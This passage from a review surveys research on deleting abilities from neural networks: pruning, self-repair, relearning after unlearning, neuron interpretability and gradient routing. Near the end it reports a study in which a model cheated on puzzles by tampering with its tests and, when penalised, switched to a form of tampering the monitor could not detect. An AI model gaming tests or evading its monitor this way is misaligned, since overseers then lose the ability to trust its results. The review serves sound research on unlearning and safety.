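Pythia is the only one of the four language models trained without dropout. Pochinkov and Schoots expected dropout to make neurons more redundant, so they were surprised that Pythia's abilities were the hardest to separate. In the scene-trained AlexNet, channel dropout had made classes depend less on single units. The two results are compatible because several redundant neurons could all be specific to code, and a method that prunes thousands of neurons could remove them together. The language models also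 differ in other ways, so dropout may not explain the difference in separability.

The method also reduced toxic language. Pruning 6.5% of the attention neurons in GPT-2 Large lowered the share of toxic comments it generated from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 18.0 to 18.5. In Llama 2, pruning 0.5% of each kind of neuron lowered the share from 1.5% to zero. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. However, the original Llama 2 produced only about 15 toxic comments in a sample of 1,000.

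Predicting tokens in code is also a rough measure of programming ability. Pochinkov and Schoots note that pruning may have removed the ability to handle text laid out like code, rather than knowledge of how to program. They did not test how much further training would restore the ability.

### Choosing neurons by their effect

In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) used selective pruning as a baseline and argued that it harms a model's other abilities because neurons have several functions. In a small Gemma model, they examined two neurons that responded strongly to programming keywords and operators. Both also responded to numbers, which the model needs for maths.

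Their own best method leaves all the neurons in place. They record the usual range of each neuron's activation in a layer while the model handles one skill, such as maths. If all the activations for a new query fall within those ranges, the system stops and returns an error message. In most tests this reduced performance on the unwanted skill by over 80% and on other skills by less than 10%. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, ranges wide enough to include every maths query could still exclude every coding query. The combined activity of many neurons can therefore separate two skills even when single neurons respond to both. But this method only blocks the skill and doesn't remove it from the model, much as masking an output only hides a class.

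In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) chose neurons by their estimated effect instead of their activity. They wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, they estimated how far the model's answer would shift if the neuron's activation on one problem were replaced by its activation on the other. The calculation resembles Zhang's for vision transformers, but it uses the difference between the two activations, so a neuron that is equally active on both problems scores zero.

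The study covered 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons, swapped in their activations from the alternative problems, and tested the model on the other 45 tasks:

| Kind of task used to choose the neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks of the same kind | Accuracy lost on other kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
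| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Over all pairs of tasks, the average loss was 25.9% when the two tasks were of the same kind and 2.5% when they were of different kinds. Setting the neurons to zero or to their mean activations gave similar results. After losing neurons important for physical reasoning, the models still wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions.

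This is good evidence that large language models have groups of neurons that matter much more for some abilities than for others, but weaker evidence that someone could delete an ability. Before ablation, the models averaged between 81% and 85% on the four kinds of task, so they still solved many problems of the affected kind afterwards. Arithmetic and code also shared many neurons, so removing coding this way would probably damage maths.

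Programming languages overlap even more. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) examined neurons specific to single programming languages, which made up less than 0.7% of the total. Ablating the C++ neurons cut performance on Java by 35.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and by 23.6% in a larger Qwen model. Ablating the Python neurons cut performance on JavaScript by 77.6% in Llama but had a negligible effect in Qwen. Ablating Llama's JavaScript neurons made it better at Python. The side effects in one model are therefore a poor guide to those in another.

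### Active neurons and necessary neurons

The gap between selectivity and importance has also reappeared in work on human languages. Earlier studies reported that switching off neurons mostly active on one language hurt the model in that language. *CRANE* (2026) uses a stricter measure, which gives a high score only if an ablation damages the chosen language and largely spares the others. Neurons picked by activity alone scored close to zero on this measure, according to *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026).

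In two studies, disabling selective neurons had a larger effect than disabling random ones. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identified 5,228 neurons tied to grammatical categories such as nouns and verbs, about 1.1% of the model's feed-forward neurons. Disabling them changed the grammatical category of the predicted next word 41.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% when the same number of random neurons were disabled in each layer. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) found that zeroing neurons specific to a culture raised perplexity on text about that culture, while zeroing random neurons had a negligible effect.

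But a random control can't show that the chosen neurons serve only the target ability, because removing neurons that the model needs for everything would also do more damage than removing random ones. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) illustrates the problem in language models specialised for one task. Removing the neurons most selective for that task brought the models close to failure at about 5% of neurons. Near 10%, the models had lost all accuracy on the task and often wrote nonsense. When the researchers instead removed neurons associated with other material, accuracy declined gradually, without complete breakdown even at 35%. The selective neurons were clearly important, but removing them also damaged the models' ability to write coherent text, which isn't specific to the task.

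### Are the most important neurons specific to any ability?

The neurons whose loss does the most damage may not be specific to any ability. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) studied two models that describe images in words. They ranked neurons separately for ten object categories, including dogs, sofas and trains, and masked more and more of the top-ranked neurons until the model stopped producing meaningful text.

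Masking five of the roughly 350,000 feed-forward neurons in LLaVA-1.5, which has 7 billion parameters, made the model collapse and produce no text. The five neurons were the same for every category, with three in the second layer and two in the second-to-last. Masking four values in the output of the feed-forward blocks also caused a collapse. Masking the same number of random neurons had a negligible effect.

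Lu and colleagues ranked LLaVA's neurons by activity alone, so a search for the neurons most active on dogs would have found these five. Removing them would have stopped the model from describing dogs, but also from describing anything else or even answering questions without an image.

The second model, InstructBLIP, was much more robust and collapsed only after losing 1,200 to 10,600 neurons, depending on the category. In both models, damage to the image-processing parts had a different effect. LLaVA failed to interpret the image only after losing 17% to 30% of the neurons in its vision encoder, and its perplexity stayed fairly stable.

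*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports similar fragility in text-only models. In a 70-billion-parameter model, it identified just three critical neurons both for a passage about polar bears and for one about the Great Wall of China.

A collapse like LLaVA's could happen even if the neurons carried little information, because later layers may rely on their output as a constant that is far from zero. Replacing each neuron's output with its mean would help to test this explanation.

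Ranking neurons only by how much their removal hurts the target ability is risky, because the neurons that every ability depends on will rank first. Pochinkov and Schoots's score avoids this by dividing by activity on general text, so a neuron that is equally active on everything scores about 1. Han and colleagues avoid it by using the difference between two similar problems. Ranking by measured effect can fail in the same way in an image classifier unless the experimenter checks the other classes.

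### Are neurons the right parts to remove?

Many researchers came to doubt that neurons were the right parts to study. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

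The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. It therefore stores each concept as a combination of neurons, and each neuron is part of many unrelated combinations. If a model stored its ability to code this way, deleting the neurons involved would also damage whatever else they helped to represent. Researchers who accept this view usually look for concepts with sparse autoencoders rather than in individual neurons.

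In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the older view. The essay analyzes "neuron poles". A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron can have two poles. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

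Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to respond to a mixture of things began with one idea and expanded to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself" as well, which contains neither sequence. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common.

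Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure is imprecise, because it depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as "one thing". *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* also reports that some critics doubt the essay changes much. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' workings are understood.

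Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) later tested another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. For every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Different neurons are weak on different tokens, so this doesn't mean that someone could delete 92% of the neurons.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

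In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features.

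Both sides could be partly right, because they aren't always talking about the same part of the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where compression is needed much more, but not in the feed-forward neurons.

### What a clean neuron would show

The damage from deleting a neuron is easier to foresee if the neuron has only one function, but that function can serve unrelated purposes. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" to the model's prediction. It does so both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is clean by their measure because "John" is a single concept. Deleting it to remove knowledge of hacking tools could also make the model worse at questions about the Bible.

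A selective neuron also need not be necessary. Morcos and colleagues found that the most selective units in image networks were no more important than the others. Shone and Dunlap found that making a language model get even one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could understand how the model recalls a fact and still find it hard to remove.

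Coding draws on many facts and concepts that other abilities also use. Even if each neuron represented only one concept, a neuron for matching brackets or counting steps would also serve other abilities, just as the snow unit in the scene classifier helped recognize ski resorts but was not specific to them. Such neurons would make it possible to identify what two abilities share, but would not make the abilities separate.

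Selective neurons may be more useful for checking whether an ability has been removed than for removing it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of models before and after training meant to remove hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to have hidden the knowledge without removing it.

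## Why do removed abilities come back, and can training make them easier to remove?

When developers remove an ability from a network, the remaining parts sometimes compensate immediately, without any training. In other cases, the ability disappears at first but returns after a little further training. Developers can make an ability easier to remove by confining it to chosen parameters while the model is learning. Small language models with those parameters deleted relearned the ability about as slowly as models trained without the relevant text.

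### Compensation without training

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured immediate compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". A token's logit is the score that the model turns into a probability. The researchers measured how much each layer mattered to the logit of the model's top answer in two ways:

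- The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit. Layer outputs add up in the residual stream, so one layer's share can be calculated separately.
- The total effect is how far the logit changes when the layer's output is replaced with its output on a different prompt and the later layers respond as usual.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect. It ought to be at least as large, because removing a layer takes away its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

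After an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often raised the top answer's logit more than before. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower that logit, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a middle layer adds 2.0 to the logit for "baseball", removing it lowers the logit by only about 0.6. Ordinary redundancy doesn't require this response, since two identical units can cover for each other without either changing. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

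McGrath and colleagues warn that earlier ablation studies, including the 2018 work by Morcos and colleagues, may have missed that a component can matter a great deal in the intact network even when removing it does little damage. But McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers from a language model, so their result doesn't show that selective feature maps in image classifiers have the same kind of backup.

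### How much of the compensation is repair?

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested smaller components on more varied text. They removed single attention heads, several of which work in parallel in each attention layer, and calculated

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

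Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated, and removing the head improved its prediction. The 70% figure from the factual prompts therefore does not apply generally.

Some of the self-repair came from how the model rescales the residual stream. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. If the divisor falls from 10 to 9.5, the other contributions grow by about 5%. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this explains roughly 30% of the self-repair. Setting a head's output to zero distorted the divisor more than replacing it with the head's output on other text, which is another reason not to rely on zero ablation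 alone.

Cancellation can also look like repair. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and some later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 even though no other component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that behave like this, and they suspect that many cases of self-repair are by-products of other mechanisms.

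Cancellation is common in intact models too. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that layers in five of seven model families tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. This could produce some apparent self-repair, since removing a layer also removes what the next layer would have reversed. It can't be the whole explanation, because Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in GPT-2, which lacks this pattern.

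Testing the pruned model reveals immediate compensation, and Pochinkov and Schoots could account for it by recalculating their neuron scores after every round of pruning. Relearning, however, appears only after someone trains the model again.

### Relearning after pruning

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, fine-tuned small pretrained models to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked the neurons by how much their mean activation differed between place names and other words. They pruned the top half by setting their weights to zero, then trained the models on the same task again.

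The table gives F1 scores for all kinds of name. F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of names it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
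| After 8 epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

In DistilBERT, the neurons most responsive to place names were concentrated in the last layer before pruning. After retraining, they were concentrated two layers earlier, which may partly be because pruning had removed more neurons from the last layer than from any other. The neurons that took over had often responded to something related before pruning. One had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" in the original model. After two epochs of retraining it responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight it also responded to "Bronze" again.

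The quick recovery is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems. The original fine-tuning took only three epochs, so recovering in two was not much faster than learning the task the first time. The retraining data also included labelled place names. The remaining parts of DistilBERT could clearly learn the task, but they may not have kept any task-specific knowledge of places.

The pruning wasn't precise either. In DistilBERT, it ruined recognition of every kind of name. In DistilGPT2, removing the place-name neurons did much less damage than removing random ones, so again the selective neurons were not the most important to the model's performance.

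### Relearning in larger models

Recent experiments have mostly tested unlearning methods that change a model's weights without deleting neurons. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), 200 steps of fine-tuning restored nearly all of the lost performance on a test of hazardous biology knowledge, and none of the methods tested prevented this. For the older methods, fine-tuning on general Wikipedia text was enough. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also reports that models can recover forgotten content from harmless training data that doesn't contain it. This kind of recovery is better evidence that the knowledge was still in the model, because the new data could not have taught it directly.

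A model may relearn an ability slowly simply because unlearning damaged its general behaviour. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after different unlearning methods. One common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), fine-tunes a model to scramble its internal activity on unwanted text. After RMU, retraining restored 27 percentage points of accuracy on questions about biology and cybersecurity. Some other versions recovered little, but only because unlearning had wrecked their general behaviour.

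The best comparison is again a model trained without the unwanted data. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) includes one, and the model produced by its most resistant method stayed close to this reference model during retraining on a tenth of the forgotten data. Fast relearning is therefore not inevitable, at least when little data is available for retraining.

### Does it help to know where a fact is stored?

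Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that where a fact appears to be stored in a model hardly predicts where an edit will work best, so locating knowledge more precisely may not make it easier to remove. They studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could state correctly. To locate a fact, they scrambled the subject of a prompt so that the model no longer gave the answer, then restored the original activity a few layers at a time to see which layers brought the answer back. Separately, they edited the weights in one layer to make the model give a chosen false answer.

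The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding information about where each fact seemed to be stored raised this to only 94.8%.

This resembles the gap between selectivity and importance, because in both cases finding information in one part of a network is little help in predicting what changing that part will do. But a selectivity index is computed from a unit's responses, whereas Hase and colleagues located facts by intervening in the network and measuring the effect. Their result is in a way more discouraging, since it means that the effect of one intervention may not predict the effect of another. However, they were overwriting facts, and an edit to a layer that doesn't store a fact might still override it, so their result doesn't show that deleting any layer would remove a fact equally well.

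### Gradient routing

Developers can decide during training where a model will learn an ability, instead of searching for it in the finished model. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) do this in *Gradient Routing* by controlling which training examples change which parts of the network.

In ordinary training, the network makes a prediction, and the training algorithm works backwards from the error to find how each weight should change. The gradient at a unit $v$ is a sum over the units $u$ that receive its output. Gradient routing multiplies each term in that sum by a number $\alpha$, which the researcher can set differently for each example:

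$$\tilde g_v = \sum_u \alpha_{v,u}\,\tilde g_u\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

Setting every $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary training, while setting one to 0 blocks the training signal along that connection. The prediction doesn't change, because it still uses the whole network.

Cloud and colleagues used this to remove a topic in three steps:

1. Add extra neurons to some layers of an untrained model.
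2. Train the model. On selected words in the unwanted text, let the extra neurons learn normally while blocking or reversing the updates to the original neurons in those layers.
3. Delete the extra neurons, then fine-tune briefly on other text to repair the damage.

The researchers tried gradient routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The unwanted stories, a fifth of the total, were those that mentioned trees, forests or woodland. When all of these stories were labeled, leaving them out of the training data produced the model that best resisted retraining on 64 of them. In that case, gradient routing was no more robust than RMU after accounting for the general damage it had done.

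It did better when some of the unwanted stories had no label, removing more than data filtering did both before and after retraining. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to what they call absorption. The labelled stories create useful features in the extra neurons, and the model also uses these features on unlabelled stories about the same subject. That leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. With filtering, every unwanted story that the filter misses trains the whole network.

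Performance on the other stories also got worse, and the damage grew as the researchers routed more text. The damage also appeared in a larger model of 0.7 billion parameters, where they routed 20 words related to virology. Deleting the chosen neurons raised the loss by 1.7 on hazardous biology text and by 1.9 on general web text. They then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general text and retrained it on two biology examples. The loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology, compared with 0.03 on general text. The deletion therefore had a lasting effect on biology in particular, which became visible only after the repair.

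### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a less disruptive version in a research programme run by Anthropic. Their method, selective gradient masking, blocks updates to the weights directly and leaves the backward signal intact. In their main experiment, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. In every layer they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons for that subject. Training then depended on the label of each article:

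| Article | Parts used for the prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | The whole network | Only the reserved weights |
| A random 10% of the other articles | Everything except the reserved weights | Only the other weights |
| The remaining articles | The whole network | All weights |

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. The rest of the network had already learned to work without those weights by training on the articles in the second row.

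A smaller experiment measured how much unwanted knowledge leaks into the rest of the network. A model with 64 million parameters was trained on stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of later removing its Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label, the final model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, a leak of 0.7%. With filtering, the model would have learned from all of the unlabeled Spanish text. Larger models leaked less, though the largest one tested was still tiny by current standards. The experiment also gave direct evidence of absorption, since Spanish text mostly affected the reserved weights even when nothing blocked its effect on the others.

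For Wikipedia, they compared the method with two filters. The weak filter left out biology articles, and the strict one also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They expressed each model's losses as the cut in training compute that would make an ordinary model equally bad. A high number is therefore good for biology and bad for everything else:

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge | Fine-tuning steps to regain biology |
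|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | about 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | about 95% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |

The filters have negative numbers for general knowledge because the compute they saved went to training on more general articles. Masking removed the most biology, and it damaged related subjects less than the strict filter did but much more than the weak filter did. Shilov and colleagues argue that masking offers the best trade-off, because it had removed more biology than either filter at any given level of other knowledge. For a developer who is content with what the weak filter removes, filtering is simpler and cheaper.

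The clearest advantage is over unlearning after training. A model treated with RMU regained its biology knowledge in 50 steps of fine-tuning. The masked model needed 350 steps, or 92 million tokens of biology, which is about two thirds of the biology in the original training data. Its slightly weaker general performance doesn't explain the slower recovery. When the researchers stopped training the filtered models early to match its general performance, the masked model still took about as long as the weakly filtered one. However, its biology performance improved faster at first, so some of the knowledge may have been only superficially removed. Anyone with enough biology text can still teach the model the subject again.

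The method has other drawbacks. The developer has to choose the subject before training, and a user could still supply the missing information in a prompt. The method also doesn't automatically give trusted users a good biology model. Before deletion, the Wikipedia model predicted biology text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. Letting biology articles change more of the shared weights raised this to 70%, but deletion then removed less of the biology knowledge. All these results measure how well small models predict text, which is only a rough guide to whether a larger model has lost a dangerous ability.

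### Larger models and unwanted behaviour

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to larger models. Sensitive subjects such as virology and cybersecurity each get their own module, which a developer can switch on or off. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the results were close to those of data filtering, and the missing knowledge was harder to recover by fine-tuning than after conventional unlearning. Anthropic, which took part in the research, calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in its production models.

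*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes using routing to stop a model from learning to cheat. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles that it could also pass by tampering with the test. Their monitor could detect only one kind of tampering. When they penalised flagged answers, the model switched to another kind and cheated on about 26% of the puzzles.

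They then added two sets of new neurons and let flagged answers change only one of them. Before they deleted this set, the model used the detectable cheat on up to 38% of the puzzles. Afterwards it hardly cheated in any way and solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before the training. In a control run where every answer could change both sets, deleting the same set left a cheating rate of about 22%, so deletion worked well only because flagged answers had been limited to one set. The original weights stayed frozen, so this version can remove what the new training adds but not what the model already knew.

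### Doesn't forcing units to specialise hurt a network?

Leavitt and Morcos found that rewarding class selectivity during training made image classifiers much less accurate. Gradient routing might do similar harm, since it also forces parts of a network to specialise.

However, the reward acted on every hidden unit, while selective gradient masking reserved under 2% of the feed-forward neurons for biology and left the others free to combine subjects in any way. Even the reserved neurons didn't have to be individually selective, because the subject could be spread across them. The classifier results are therefore weak evidence against confining one subject to a small block, and the measured loss of general knowledge was equivalent to only about 5% of the training compute.

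The objection is stronger when someone tries to divide up a whole network. Cloud and colleagues did something close to this with an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100. They routed half of the classes to one half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, and the rest to the other half. The classes separated clearly, but accuracy fell significantly, and brief checks suggested that the routing was the cause. Each half may have had to learn its own version of features that the classes would normally share. Cloud and colleagues also suspect that giving many concepts separate regions would make a language model considerably worse at predicting text.
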